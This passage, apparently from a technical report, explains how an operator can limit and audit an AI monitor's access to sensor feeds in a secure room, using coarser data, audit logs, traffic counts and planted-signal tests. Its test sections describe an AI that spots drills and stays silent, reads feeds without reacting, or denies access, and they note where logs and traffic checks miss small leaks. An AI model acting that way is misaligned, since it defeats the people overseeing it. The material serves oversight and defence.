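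A volunteer watched a cleanroom corridor for three days to find out how often real conversations meet these conditions. Near the entrance, 17 of 67 people met them, and elsewhere 7 of 57 did. These figures probably overstate the danger, because somebody who walks past a sensor is within 1.2 metres of it for at most 2.4 metres of their path. At a normal pace that takes less than two seconds, which is enough time to say about four words. A sensor could pick up more from people who stop to talk by the door.

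Radio waves can also measure vibrations from speech. Tamiti and colleagues cite several systems that do this with short-wavelength radar, but judge that none reconstructed fully intelligible speech. An operator who replaces a camera with a radar presence detector should still ask how detailed the detector's data are.

### What equipment readings reveal

The pressure sensor's ordinary readings may reveal more than any speech in them. CISA and ASD's ACSC distinguish passing measurements of voltage, temperature, pressure and flow from engineering documents, such as network diagrams and equipment lists, that stay valuable for years. The agencies warn that even the measurements, which look worthless an hour later, can reveal intellectual property and patterns of activity.

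A furnace's temperature readings over time, for example, show how hot it ran and for how long, which may be most of a secret recipe. The AI can learn this directly from the measurements the instruments are meant to provide, without a side channel.

The agencies warn that a model trained on such measurements may also retain them. Suppose a maintenance model learns that the control room's power use rises every second Friday at two, when a meeting takes place. If someone later asks the model for a forecast, it will include the rise, even if the operator has deleted every meter reading. To prevent this, the operator would have to leave the meeting hours out of the training data, or replace them with typical values so that the gaps don't reveal when the meetings take place.

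### Why processing cannot add information

How much an AI system could ever extract from a feed has a mathematical limit. Let *X* be what happened in the room, *Y* the feed and *Z* anything that the AI computes from the feed. The mutual information

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X* | *Y*)

measures in bits how much the feed reveals about the room. *H*(*X*) is the uncertainty about the room before anyone sees the feed, and *H*(*X* | *Y*) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. The data-processing inequality states that

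if *X* → *Y* → *Z*, then *I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*).

The arrows mean that *Z* depends on the room only through the feed, so no processing can add information about the room. If the AI receives only an hourly average of the air pressure, no future model can recover a conversation from it. Removing detail before the feed reaches the AI therefore gives lasting protection, whereas a test of what today's models can extract does not.

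Ji and colleagues found that a language model given only the software's transcripts raised the share of correct words from 52.1% to 60.1%. This is consistent with this rule, because the model had no other information about the conversation. It used patterns in English to make better use of what was already in the transcript. Its corrections were guesses, which fixed 27% of the important words that were wrong but introduced errors in about 7% of those that were right, so a fluent reconstruction can contain words that nobody said.

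The inequality no longer limits the AI to one feed's information when it has a second source. For two feeds *Y*₁ and *Y*₂,

*I*(*X*; *Y*₁, *Y*₂) = *I*(*X*; *Y*₁) + *I*(*X*; *Y*₂ | *Y*₁).

The last term is the information the second feed adds for someone who already has the first. It is never negative, and it can be larger than what the second feed reveals alone.

### A meeting that neither feed shows

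This hypothetical example covers 100 working hours in the control room. Every hour, the AI monitor receives a door count and a power reading, each of which is either normal or high.

| What happened | Hours | Door count | Power use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential meeting | 10 | High | High |
| Shift handover | 40 | High | Normal |
| Equipment test | 40 | Normal | High |
| Nothing unusual | 10 | Normal | Normal |

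The door count is high in 50 hours, and only 10 of them contain a meeting. With this feed alone, an AI system's best guess would always be that there is no meeting, because the chance of one is never above 20%. The same is true of the power reading. But with both feeds, the AI can identify every meeting, because only a meeting makes both readings high.

The uncertainty about whether a given hour contains a meeting is 0.469 bits. Each feed alone removes 0.108 bits, and the two together remove all 0.469, which is more than twice the sum of their separate contributions. In a real building, a handover would sometimes coincide with an equipment test. If that happened in two further hours, both readings would be high in 12 hours, and the AI would still be right to infer a meeting in 10 of them.

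### Do laboratory results apply to a real site?

A fair objection is that these attacks rarely work outside the laboratory. The experiments used loud speech, short distances and mostly one speaker at a time. The attacks also need rapid sampling, but a building's log may keep only one pressure reading a minute. The AI monitor is unlikely to learn from the ventilation system what the managers said.

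However, an AI system with permanent access gets many attempts. If only one conversation in 500 were recoverable and 20 took place each week, the chance of recovering at least one over a year would be about seven in eight. A vendor that keeps the data can also reprocess it when methods improve, as they have recently. Earlier software for phone motion data typically needed many hours of recordings from the target phone. Ji and colleagues trained theirs entirely on simulated data. It still did better than an earlier method, which got 36.6% of the words right after they rebuilt it and trained it on about 24 hours of recordings from each phone.

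The objection also doesn't undermine ordinary inference, since door counters and power meters work in the field every day. An operator with limited time should therefore begin with badge logs, calendars and power readings. The operator can then slow down the fast sensors, which is often cheap.

### Making the data coarser

The simplest defence against recovered speech is to send fewer readings per second. A sensor can faithfully record vibrations only up to half the rate at which it takes readings. At 500 readings per second, the limit is 250 hertz, which covers the basic pitch of most voices but few of the higher frequencies that distinguish one word from another. The table compares the share of words that the software got wrong.

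| Readings per second | Phone motion data | Ventilation pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Not tested | 20% |
| 800 to 1,000 | 48% | 26% |
| 400 to 500 | 68% | 38% |
| 160 to 250 | 98% | Unintelligible |

Both columns show the same decline, though they are not directly comparable because the teams used different speech and software. Ji and colleagues note that even at about 200 readings per second, earlier attacks could pick out digits or a few fixed words. Lowering the rate by skipping readings also leaves distorted traces of the higher frequencies, so the operator should filter or average the signal first. The limit must apply to every route by which data leave the device, since Android's limit covered one route and the camera supplied another.

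Some ventilation systems need fast readings to stay stable. The operator can keep these in the local controller and send the AI a slower version. Tamiti and colleagues also suggest damping the sound before it reaches the sensor, with foam or with an air tube longer than a metre.

Aggregation, which replaces individual readings with totals or averages, works well against inferences from combined feeds. In the example, suppose the AI receives only one total from each feed every two hours. A meeting followed by a quiet hour then produces the same high door count and high power reading as a handover followed by an equipment test, so the AI can no longer tell the two apart. Aggregation also hides short faults. A failing bearing may show up only as a fast vibration, so a maintenance model needs a sensor or controller that measures this vibration on site and releases only the result.

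Operators can easily add noise in a way that lets an AI average it out. Suppose a meeting raises power use by 500 watts, and the operator adds a separate random error, typically 600 watts, to a reading taken every second. A single reading reveals little, but averaging *n* readings divides the error by √*n*, so over an hour's 3,600 readings it shrinks to 10 watts and the meeting is obvious. Adding the noise once, to the hourly figure, is better. But if the meeting recurs every Friday, an AI can still average out the noise by comparing many Fridays.

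Delaying a feed protects facts that matter only at the time, such as whether the managers are in the room. It also gives the operator a chance to withhold readings from a meeting before they reach the AI. But the delay doesn't remove anything from the data, so a transcript is just as revealing a day later.

### Reviewing feeds in combination

Operators usually approve feeds one at a time, and each feed in the example would pass. Checking every combination is rarely practical, because ten feeds form 1,013 combinations of two or more. Operators can instead start from the facts that must stay secret, such as when the managers meet or when the plant runs at full output.

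For each fact, an analyst on the operator's side can train a model on all the permitted feeds together, using past dates when the answer is known, and then test it on other dates. In the example, always guessing "no meeting" is right 90% of the time. If the model does clearly better, the feeds contain information that the AI system could also find. The analyst can then remove or coarsen one feed at a time to see which feeds that information comes from.

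If a test model does no better than guessing, that is only weak evidence that the feeds are safe, since a more capable model might succeed with the same data. The analyst should also include in the test whatever the AI can obtain elsewhere, such as the room calendar or a public holiday list. A new feed needs a fresh review even if it looks harmless, because it may reveal something sensitive when combined with data the AI already has.

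## What can logs and audits show?

An audit log records which reader obtained which data and when. After the managers' meeting, the control room's operator could check the log to see whether the AI monitor received anything between two and three o'clock. The answer is only as reliable as the log, and many logs leave out information the operator needs.

### What a useful record contains

In these sample entries, the AI monitor watches the control room until the operator cancels its key just before the meeting.

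| Item | Example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | AI monitor, under its own account | A guard's viewing looks the same as the monitor's |
| Feed | Control-room camera, live video | Nobody can tell which room or sensor the entry concerns |
| Time | 13:52:10 to 14:00:00 | Nobody can tell whether delivery overlapped with the meeting |
| Amount | 14,100 frames, 235 MB | Nobody can compare the log with the network traffic |
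| Purpose | Smoke and fall detection | An auditor can't spot use for another task |
| Change of settings | Shift supervisor cancelled the monitor's key at 13:59:58 | Nobody can tell who opened or closed the feed |

The log should record how much data was delivered, because a video stream can run for days. If the log has an entry only when a reader opens a stream, and the AI monitor opened its stream on Monday, Friday's log will be empty even if the monitor received video of an entire meeting that day. The log therefore needs regular entries while a stream is running, such as one a minute with the number of frames delivered. It should also include refused requests, because they show what the AI monitor tried to get.

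The purpose is the least reliable item. A reader usually states its own purpose, and the gatekeeper has no way to check it.

Microsoft publishes the format of its audit records for Copilot. Each record identifies the user, the time and the application, and lists the files or emails that Copilot accessed. For each file or email, the record can also give the action (such as read or modify), whether it succeeded, the sensitivity label and any policy that blocked access. This covers most of the table, but not the amount. The format has a size field for messages, but Microsoft doesn't currently use it.

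Each change to the settings needs its own log entry, with the old value, the new value and the person responsible. Changing an AI agent's settings can affect its security and behaviour, as Microsoft notes in its documentation for Copilot Studio, a tool for building such agents. Without these entries, an auditor who finds the AI monitor's feed closed on Friday evening can't tell whether somebody opened it for ten minutes that afternoon.

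A detailed log is sensitive too. If the AI monitor can read it, the monitor can infer from the cancelled key that a confidential meeting took place at two. The operator should therefore withhold the log from the AI.

### Why the gatekeeper has to write the log

The AI monitor's own list of what it opened would be weak evidence. An intruder who controls the monitor can leave entries out, and a language model asked what it has read may omit an item or include one it never read. Even an accurate list may not show where the information originally came from. If the monitor reads "six people in control room" in the alert log, it may record only that it opened a text file.

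The gatekeeper is better placed to keep the log because it releases the data, so it can write each entry before it lets the data through, whatever the AI monitor does afterwards. The operator also has to decide what happens when the gatekeeper can't write an entry, for instance because the disk is full. The safest rule for the meeting is to send the AI monitor no data until the gatekeeper can write entries again, keep the guards' picture on and sound an alarm at their desk.

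However, the gatekeeper can record only the requests that go through it, so the guards' recorder and every other program that can pass information on need their own logs.

### What chained hashes reveal

Someone could still alter the log later. A common protection uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short number of fixed length. Changing even one letter produces a completely different number, and with a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to construct two texts that have the same number.

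In a hash chain, each entry's hash also depends on the previous hash. If *r*ᵢ is entry number *i* and *H* is the hash function, then

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *r*ᵢ)

Suppose somebody later changes entry 212 so that it names a guard instead of the AI monitor. When an auditor recalculates the chain, *h*₂₁₂ no longer matches the stored value. Deleting the entry or swapping it with another also breaks the chain.

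An administrator who controls the whole log can get around this by recalculating every hash from entry 212 onwards, which a computer can do quickly. The operator therefore has to copy the latest hash regularly to a place the administrator can't reach, such as a separate computer in the security office. If anyone then changes an entry made before the last copy, the chain will no longer match the copied hash. If the operator makes a copy only every few hours, somebody could rewrite the entries for a one-hour meeting before the next copy, so it is better to copy the hash at the start and end of the meeting.

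A hash chain can't show that the gatekeeper left out an entry. If the gatekeeper sends video to the AI monitor without recording it, the next entry simply follows the previous one and every hash is correct. Secure hardware that protects the log has the same limit. A correct hash also doesn't show that an entry was true when the gatekeeper wrote it.

If the gatekeeper writes "no frames sent to AI monitor" in its log every minute, a missing entry shows that logging stopped. But faulty software could keep writing that line while sending video, so the operator also needs a frame count from a source other than the gatekeeper.

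### Files missing from Copilot's log

In July 2025, Zack Korman, the chief technology officer of the security training company Pistachio, found that in some circumstances Microsoft 365 Copilot's audit record did not name a file that Copilot had used in its answer. Korman describes the discovery in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*. He noticed the problem by accident while generating log entries to test a product.

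The fault could occur by chance, or a user could cause it deliberately. An employee planning to join a competitor could have gone through company documents without leaving the usual trace. The ordinary file-access entries would not have shown this, because Microsoft records the files Copilot opens separately from those users open themselves.

Korman reported the fault to Microsoft immediately. By July 10 Copilot's behaviour had changed, though Microsoft's tracking page still listed the report as one its staff were trying to reproduce. On August 2 Microsoft told him the full fix would arrive on August 17. It rated the flaw "important", which is below "critical", and did not give it a CVE number, the standard public identifier for a security flaw. On August 14 Microsoft said it had no plans to disclose the problem. heise online's *AI assistant* also reported that the company had not informed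 customers or the public.

Microsoft said it didn't issue a CVE number because customers had nothing to install, but they did have old records to reconsider. A hospital that had searched its log in June 2025 and concluded that nobody had used Copilot to open a patient's file could no longer rely on that conclusion. The fix didn't add the missing names to old records, and without a notice the hospital had no reason to look again.

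It is unclear how many records were incomplete. Korman argues that the fault was so easy to trigger that any organisation using Copilot before August 18 probably had gaps. He learned that Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had disclosed the fault a year earlier, so the gaps may go back at least that far.

*Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records*, from Office 365 for IT Pros, gives some independent evidence that the fix works. The tester repeated the kind of request that had caused the problem, and the new audit record named the files. One test in one organisation can't show that every gap is closed, but any customer could repeat it. The 2025 problem differed from the 2026 failure with labelled emails, in which Copilot read emails that a policy should have blocked. In 2025, Copilot's access may have been legitimate, and only the record of it was wrong.

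According to Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026), Copilot Studio also failed in August and September 2025 to log the publication of agents and some changes to their sharing, authentication and logging settings. Microsoft fixed this by October 5, but Datadog later found that two of these four kinds of event were again not being logged consistently. This was still the case in March 2026. An operator who tested the log only once, in October, would not have known that the problem had returned.

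### The licence-plate cameras in Mountain View

In May 2024 the city council of Mountain View, California, approved a contract with Flock Safety, which supplies licence-plate cameras and hosts their data. The cameras photograph the backs of passing cars, and the system compares the plates with a list of vehicles linked to crimes or missing people. The first camera went live on August 14, 2024, and the thirtieth in January 2026.

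KQED reported that a police department using Flock can share its data nationwide, statewide or only with agencies it adds one by one. Mountain View wanted the last option. California law prohibits sharing this data with federal or out-of-state agencies, and the city's policy required other California agencies to get permission and sign an agreement. About 75 agencies had permission.

The City of Mountain View's *City statement on Flock Safety Automated License Plate Reader System* (2026) disclosed that a nationwide search setting was on from August to November 2024, when the city had one camera. Federal bodies searched that camera's data, including two offices of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives and an Air Force base in Virginia. A statewide setting covered 29 of the 30 cameras until January 5, 2026, when the police found it and turned it off, eleven days before the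 thirtieth camera was installed.

The Mountain View Voice (2026), a local newspaper, had requested the search records the previous summer. It found that more than 250 California agencies that lacked permission had searched the city's data roughly 600,000 times between December 2024 and December 2025.

A search may return nothing. Someone looking for one car may query every camera in the state, and the car may never have been in Mountain View. Flock kept no records that could show whether the federal searches had obtained any of the city's data, so the claim that nothing was delivered might be true for those three months, but nobody can confirm it.

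### Why the audits missed it

The Mountain View police audited the system, but police chief Mike Canfield told the Mountain View Voice that the audits had largely covered searches by the city's own officers. In a later report to the council, the department said it had also reviewed outside access at "random intervals" and found no violations. The report does not explain why those reviews missed the unapproved agencies.

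More than three-quarters of the agencies that searched the data lacked approval, even if all 75 approved agencies were among them. An auditor who picked five of the searching agencies at random would have had less than one chance in 1,000 of picking only approved ones. The auditors probably either didn't compare the names with the approved list or used records that left out the statewide searches. More frequent audits of the same kind would probably not have helped.

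The police found the settings during what they call a network audit. The city says the department did the audit on its own initiative, while Canfield said the newspaper's request partly prompted it.

Police in Berkeley, another California city, discovered through a review of outside searches in July 2025 that other agencies had searched the city's data using the terms "ICE" and "CBP", according to the Berkeley Police Accountability Board's *Police Accountability Board Recommendations to Council* (2026). The terms are the initials of two federal immigration agencies.

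### Who turned the settings on?

The city and Flock disagree about who was responsible for turning on the nationwide setting. The city said in a statement that Flock did it without the police department's permission or knowledge. Flock's spokeswoman answered that settings "are always under the control of the agency", according to Palo Alto Daily Post's *Mountain View Council votes to get rid of license plate cameras* (2026). Brian Hofer, who runs the privacy group Secure Justice, told KQED that the police had most likely turned it on themselves without understanding the consequences, as he said had happened in Illinois and Colorado.

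One click on the administration page could turn either search setting on or off. Flock could not tell the police how the settings came to be on, because the relevant logs did not exist at the time. The police say nobody mentioned the settings in any meeting or training session, which is consistent with either explanation.

In a February 3 email to California police agencies, Flock Safety (2026) wrote that customers own and control their data and can always see their sharing settings and every instance of sharing. This is hard to reconcile with the missing records from 2024, though the email may describe the system after its upgrades. Flock acknowledged that clearer guidance and stronger safeguards would have helped its customers. It had disabled nationwide searches for all California agencies in March 2025.

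A month later, in *Flock Implements Enhanced Guardrails Across California* (2026), Flock Safety accepted "full accountability" for inadvertent sharing in California and said its earlier logging was too limited to determine the cause in every case. It also announced that it now permanently logs every change to sharing settings. Such a log might have settled the dispute in a few minutes if it had existed in August 2024.

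### The end of the contract

Mountain View Police Chief Mike Canfield turned off all 30 Flock cameras on February 2, 2026. In *Message to the Community from Police Chief Mike Canfield* (2026), he apologised for giving residents assurances that "were not grounded in the Flock system's actual practice". He still considered the cameras useful, and the police credited them with helping in 194 burglary cases and with identifying or arresting 41 suspects. The council voted unanimously on February 24 to end the contract, and the city announced in *City Council Terminates ALPR Contract with Flock Safety* (2026) that Flock's cameras would come down as soon as possible.

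Other cities did the same over the following months. The San Diego and Santa Ana councils voted on consecutive days in November 2026 to end their Flock contracts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Santa Ana suspends its Flock license plate reader camera system* (2026). Los Angeles police had declined to renew theirs in July over privacy concerns, but were preparing to install hundreds of plate readers from a competitor, Axon. Switching vendors solves the problem only if the police can check the new vendor's settings and logs better than they could check Flock's.

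### What carries over to a secure site

Mountain View ran a city network of roadside cameras, using a Flock product designed for sharing. The unwanted access came from police agencies and other public bodies, not an AI system. A military base or nuclear plant would not normally join a nationwide search service. It can also run its own recorder and network, so its operator can collect evidence that Mountain View could not get.

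Unknown settings are the problem most likely to recur. Mountain View's police believed the system followed their policy, but nobody compared the policy with every available setting. An AI vendor's product may have dozens of settings, and an update can add another that is on by default.

An approved reader may also pass data on. Mountain View had approved El Cajon's police department, which ran about 7,000 searches in the period the newspaper examined. California's attorney general was suing El Cajon for allegedly sharing plate data with more than 100 agencies in other states. Mountain View's log could show El Cajon's searches but not who saw the results. In the control room, the guards' recorder and the second AI agent could pass data on in the same way.

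Other cities found feeds open that should have been closed. The Record's *California city turns off Flock cameras after company shared data without authorization* reported that officials in Eugene, Oregon, and Cambridge, Massachusetts, complained that Flock had left cameras active after being asked to turn them off. Eugene learned of a reactivated camera from a member of the public, according to the Berkeley board. KTVU's *Class action lawsuit alleges Flock license plate readers violate CA law* reported that an audit in El Cerrito, California, found further federal access when the settings should have prevented it. El Cerrito's police chief said that Flock had since added safeguards and that the department does not control such sharing in the current version.

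### Counting the frames

A secure site can compare its logs with the traffic on its network. Suppose the control room's camera takes 30 frames a second, or 18,000 in ten minutes, and sends them directly to each reader. If the guards' recorder is the only reader, the camera sends 18,000 frames and the recorder receives all of them.

If the AI monitor opens its own stream, the camera sends everything twice, and its outgoing traffic rises to 36,000 frames. An auditor who counts 36,000 frames on the camera's cable but finds only 18,000 in the log knows that half of the traffic wasn't logged. A hash chain can't reveal these unrecorded deliveries.

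With multicast, where the network switches make the copies, the camera's count stays at 18,000 however many readers there are:

| Arrangement | Leaving the camera | Arriving at the recorder | Arriving at the AI monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorder only, either method | 18,000 | 18,000 | 0 |
| Both readers, separate streams | 36,000 | 18,000 | 18,000 |
| Both readers, multicast | 18,000 | 18,000 | 18,000 |

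The first and last rows are identical at the camera. To tell them apart, the auditor has to count the frames that leave the network at every port with a reader behind it, including ports that should be unused. If the camera sends *S* frames by multicast and *R*ⱼ of them leave through port *j*, the number of complete copies is

*k* = (*R*₁ + *R*₂ + … + *R*ₙ) / *S*

Here *k* is 36,000 / 18,000 = 2, so there is one reader too many. The auditor doesn't count cables between switches as readers' ports, because that would count the same copy twice.

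Switches count packets and bytes, not video frames. At 4 Mbit/s, ten minutes of video comes to 300 MB, or about 214,000 packets of 1,400 bytes each. The AI monitor's port will also carry video from other rooms. If the monitor is allowed five other cameras at the same data rate, it should receive about 1.5 GB in ten minutes, and 1.8 GB would suggest a sixth. Many switches can count traffic by source, which makes the extra camera easier to identify.

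The auditor has to do the same for the recorder, because the recorder can forward the video under its own address. If the recorder receives 300 MB and sends 300 MB to the guards' screen, the counts agree. If it sends out another 300 MB, the auditor has to find out why. This check has to continue after the managers leave, because the AI monitor could fetch the recording at four o'clock.

### What the counts can miss

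Traffic counts work well for detecting complete copies of the video but poorly for detecting small amounts of data. People speak about 9,000 words in an hour, and a plain-text transcript takes up roughly 54 kB. The video of the same hour takes up 1.8 GB, more than 30,000 times as much, so no auditor would notice the transcript in a traffic total.

Traffic counts rarely match exactly, because networks lose and repeat packets. If the operator accepts a difference of 0.1% on a link that carries 300 MB every ten minutes, 300 kB can go unaccounted for in that time without raising an alarm. Ten minutes of intelligible speech at 2.4 kbit/s needs only 180 kB. The operator should therefore block all connections that the AI monitor doesn't need, so that the expected count on them is zero and any traffic is a fault.

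Some devices that read a feed have no port of their own. An AI chip inside a camera processes the frames before they reach the network. On a wireless network, several devices can pick up the same transmission. Someone may also have attached a device that copies the signal directly from the cable. The auditor has to inspect the equipment to find these devices.

### An audit routine

These steps combine the logs with the counts:

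1. Compare the settings with the approved list. The auditor exports every setting from the camera, stream server, recorder and AI monitor, and treats any that nobody can explain as a fault. If a setting has changed since the last audit, the log should contain a matching entry.
2. Count all readers. This includes other organisations, automatic accounts and the vendor's support staff. The auditor compares each name with the approved list, since an audit limited to the operator's own people would repeat Mountain View's mistake.
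3. Reconcile the sender with the receivers. What left each sensor has to match what arrived at all the readers, and both have to match the log.
4. Keep the records outside the vendor's control. The gatekeeper sends each entry straight to a computer that neither the vendor nor the AI system can change. The traffic counts should come from the operator's own switches.
5. Repeat the whole routine after each update, including updates that the vendor installs without asking.

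The operator also has to keep the records long enough. For AI applications made by other companies, Microsoft keeps audit records for 180 days. Mountain View's statewide setting was on for 509 days, so with a 180-day log, the police would have lost the first eleven months of records by the time they found that the setting was on.

The last step can be hard to organise because the operator may not know that an update has happened. The Flock contract proposed in Berkeley would let the company make any upgrade it considers necessary to stay competitive, without the city's consent. The Berkeley board recommended requiring Flock to get written consent before it activates or changes any feature that affects access to data. An operator could ask an AI vendor for the same term, and compare software version numbers daily in case the vendor breaks it.

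After an update, the auditor should test the log as well as the settings. For example, a guard could open a known recording, and the AI monitor could open a harmless file it is allowed to read. Both should appear in the log with the right name, time and amount. Korman found the gap in Copilot's records with this kind of test.

The Berkeley board recommended auditing access logs at least monthly. If audits happen every 30 days and catch every fault, a fault that begins at a random time goes undetected for 15 days on average. That delay may be tolerable for a plant's maintenance data but not for a one-hour meeting. In the control room, the auditor should check the settings shortly before two o'clock, while there is still time to postpone the meeting, and compare the counts as soon as it ends.

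Someone other than the system's administrator should do the audit, because the administrator might overlook or hide a mistake. Mountain View's police concluded that a department should appoint a dedicated auditor or specialist before it introduces a system this complex. If the counts don't match and nobody can explain the difference, the operator should assume the AI monitor received data from the meeting and ask the vendor to preserve its records before they expire.

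## Can someone outside the system test whether a feed is being read?

Relying on logs and traffic counts means trusting the equipment that produces them. A tester can also work from outside the system, without the vendor's help, by placing a known event in front of a sensor and watching for a reaction, or by measuring the signals a device gives off. These methods can catch an AI system that reads a forbidden feed, but finding nothing is weaker evidence of compliance than people tend to assume.

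### Noninterference

The most demanding claim about the control room is that nothing its camera and microphone capture influences the AI monitor's output. Computer scientists call this property noninterference. Goguen and Meseguer defined it in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982) for computers that several people share. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second can see. According to SRI, the research institute where they worked, the idea became a formal basis for military systems that hold information at several levels of secrecy.

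To apply the definition, take a complete history *w* of everything that all users did. Delete every action by the group, and call the shortened history *P*(*w*). The group does not interfere with a given user if, for every possible history,

out(*w*) = out(*P*(*w*))

where out is what that user sees at the end.

In the control room, the camera and microphone are the group, and the user is anyone who receives the AI monitor's output. If noninterference holds, that output is the same as it would be with the sensors' inputs deleted from the history, so it doesn't depend on what they captured. Goguen and Meseguer assumed a machine that always gives the same output for the same history. For AI models that vary their answers, the probability of each output must stay the same.

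The definition also covers systems that include manual work, so a guard who types what he sees into the alert log is part of the system under test. However, Goguen and Meseguer left out conclusions that a user draws from permitted information, such as a badge log.

### Why tests can refute the claim but not prove it

In *A Theory of Black-Box Tests*, Torabi Dashti and Basin (2020) worked out what a tester can learn about a system from its inputs and outputs alone. They distinguish obligations, which require a system to do something, from prohibitions, which require it not to. "The AI monitor can detect a fall" is an obligation, and one detected fall proves it. "The AI monitor never reacts to the control room's camera" is a prohibition, so one reaction refutes it, but no number of tests without a reaction can prove it.

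Tests sample only part of the system's behaviour, so they can show some of what it does but not that it does nothing else. This is true even if there are only a few possible inputs to try, because the system may react differently next time. To rule that out, the tester needs information from another source, such as the design of the software.

Noninterference is harder to test than most prohibitions because the test has to compare at least two runs of the system. Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *Monitoring Hyperproperties*, explain that standard techniques for checking a program while it runs can't make such comparisons. If the AI monitor mentions six people in the control room, it may have made them up, so the tester has to compare this output with the output when the room is empty and everything else is the same. If a program always gives the same output for the same input, one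 difference is enough to refute noninterference. An AI model's output can vary between identical runs, so the tester has to repeat both runs and compare how often each output occurs.

### Planted signals

A planted signal is a known, harmless event that a tester puts before a sensor to see whether the AI system responds. For the AI monitor, which detects falls, the signal could be a dummy that tips over. For an AI note-taker, it could be a spoken phrase. The test works as follows:

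1. With the feed open, the tester repeats the signal and counts how often the AI responds. If it never responds, the signal is unsuitable, and silence later on would mean nothing.
2. The operator closes the feed, and the tester repeats the same signal.
3. The tester mixes in trials without the signal, in an order drawn by lot. Everything else stays the same, so if the tester badges in before tipping the dummy, he also badges in when he leaves it standing.
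4. The tester keeps checking the AI's output for days, because it may index a recording overnight.

The trials without a signal reveal false alarms. Suppose that with the feed closed, the AI monitor reports a fall in 8 of 40 trials. If 4 of the reports come from the 20 trials without the dummy, the monitor is probably producing false alarms. If all 8 come from the 20 trials with the dummy, that would happen by chance only about 1 time in 600.

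A response doesn't show which path the information took. The AI monitor may have a hidden connection to the camera, or it may have read about the dummy's fall in the guards' alert log. The tester can repeat the trials while the operator closes the other paths one at a time. The microphone needs separate trials using a sound with no visible effect, because a dummy that lands with a thud tests the camera and the microphone at once.

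### What a silent result is worth

If the AI responds to each signal with probability *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of no response in *n* trials is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If none of *n* trials produces a response, the 95% upper bound on the response rate is the rate at which that result would have a 5% chance of occurring. Any higher rate would make the result less likely. The bound is close to 3/*n*, so it is about 1% after 300 trials with no response.

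A rate of 1% may still be too high. If the managers' meeting contained 60 moments as noticeable as the planted signal, an AI that responded to 1% of them would have a 45% chance of responding at least once. Running 300 trials, at one every two minutes, also takes ten hours. The hour before the meeting leaves time for only 30, which gives an upper bound of about 10% on the response rate.

The tester can use the response rate with the feed open to work out how many trials are necessary. The table assumes that an AI secretly reading the feed would respond as often when the feed is supposed to be closed as when it is open.

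| How often a reading AI responds | Chance that it stays silent in 20 trials | Trials for a 95% chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | About 1 in a million | 5 |
| 20% | 1.2% | 14 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |

Twenty trials without a response are fairly good evidence that a feed is not being read if the AI normally responds to what it reads one time in five, but almost worthless if it responds one time in a hundred. A tester can often save time by finding a signal that gets a more reliable response instead of running more trials.

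The signal should also be hard to guess. Suppose the tester holds up a card with a random three-digit number and asks an AI agent what the card showed. An agent that only guesses has a 26% chance of being right at least once in 300 trials. With six-digit numbers, the chance falls to 0.03%, so a single correct answer is strong evidence that information from the card reached the agent.

These figures apply only to the conditions of the test. If the AI monitor regains access after a restart or a software update, earlier trials can't reveal it. Three hundred trials on one afternoon may also share the same settings and fault, which would make them less informative than the formula implies. It is better to spread the trials over several days and include a restart.

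### Reading without responding

The calculations so far concern how often the AI responds, so they do not cover a system that receives and keeps the video without visibly reacting. For example, the vendor may store the frames to train a later model, or the model may have instructions to ignore the control room. In both cases, the AI can respond normally while the feed is open and stop responding once it is supposedly closed, even though the data still arrive.

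Suppose the operator thinks there is a 10% chance that the AI monitor still reads the closed feed, split equally between the possibility that it responds to 20% of signals and the possibility that it never responds. After 20 trials without a response, the operator can nearly rule out the first possibility. But the chance that the monitor is reading the feed has fallen only to 5.3%, and more trials without a response would barely lower it, because this test can't detect a monitor that reads the feed but never responds.

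A capable AI system may also recognise the test. It could detect that dummies fall in the control room only when a particular technician is on duty, or find the test in the room calendar. If it recognises nine tests out of ten and doesn't respond to those, its response rate falls from 20% to 2%, and the chance of no response in 20 trials rises from 1.2% to 67%. A safety monitor that has learned to ignore drills would behave the same way, so this doesn't require an intention to deceive.

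The tester can make a test harder to recognize by using ordinary events, such as a colleague leaving a red folder on a chair, and by keeping the test schedule out of every system the AI can read. But nobody can be sure that a test looks ordinary to the AI, which may detect patterns that people miss.

### Asking the AI about its access

Asking the AI system whether it can see the camera is not a reliable test. A language model bases its answer on its training, its instructions and the rest of its input, and it usually can't check which connections supply that input or whether the vendor keeps another copy. If its instructions include a false statement that the camera is off, it will probably repeat it.

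Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its models broke into three organisations' real systems during tests in which the models were told they had no internet access. A misconfiguration had left the access open, and neither Anthropic nor its testing partner had checked every route beforehand.

A denial is also weak evidence, because an AI system would usually deny reading the feed whether or not it does. Suppose a system that reads the feed would deny it 90% of the time, and a system that doesn't would deny it 95% of the time. An operator who thought there was a 10% chance that the system was reading the feed should lower that estimate only to 9.5% after a denial. An admission isn't conclusive either, since models invent details, as Meta's Muse may have done with the two bank balances.

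Asking the AI for a fact it could only get from the feed is more useful than asking whether it has access. If it correctly gives the six-digit number on a card shown only to the control room's camera, that is strong evidence that it has access, even if it denies it. If it doesn't give the number, the operator learns little more than from any other trial in which the AI shows no sign of reading the feed.

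### Measuring network traffic

The operator can check the AI monitor's network connection for the feed. This could reveal that the AI is reading the feed without responding to it, because the video uses bandwidth either way. The earlier comparison of traffic with logs counts complete copies of the video. A tester can learn more by combining traffic measurement with planted signals.

Video compression usually sends less data when the picture is still. If somebody walks around the control room, the camera's traffic rises, and so does the traffic to every reader of the live stream. Encryption hides the picture but usually not the amount of data. The tester can have someone walk around during ten randomly chosen minutes out of 20, keep the room still for the other ten, and measure how much data reaches the AI monitor each minute. If the traffic were unrelated to the movement, the ten busiest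 minutes would be exactly the ten with movement in only about 1 in 185,000 tests.

The test misses streams with a constant data rate and recordings that the AI collects later. Video from other rooms may also hide the difference.

Even if no video traffic appears, the AI may still be reading a feed. A transcript of speech at 150 words a minute needs only about 120 bits per second, and a head count sent once a minute as a single byte needs 0.13.

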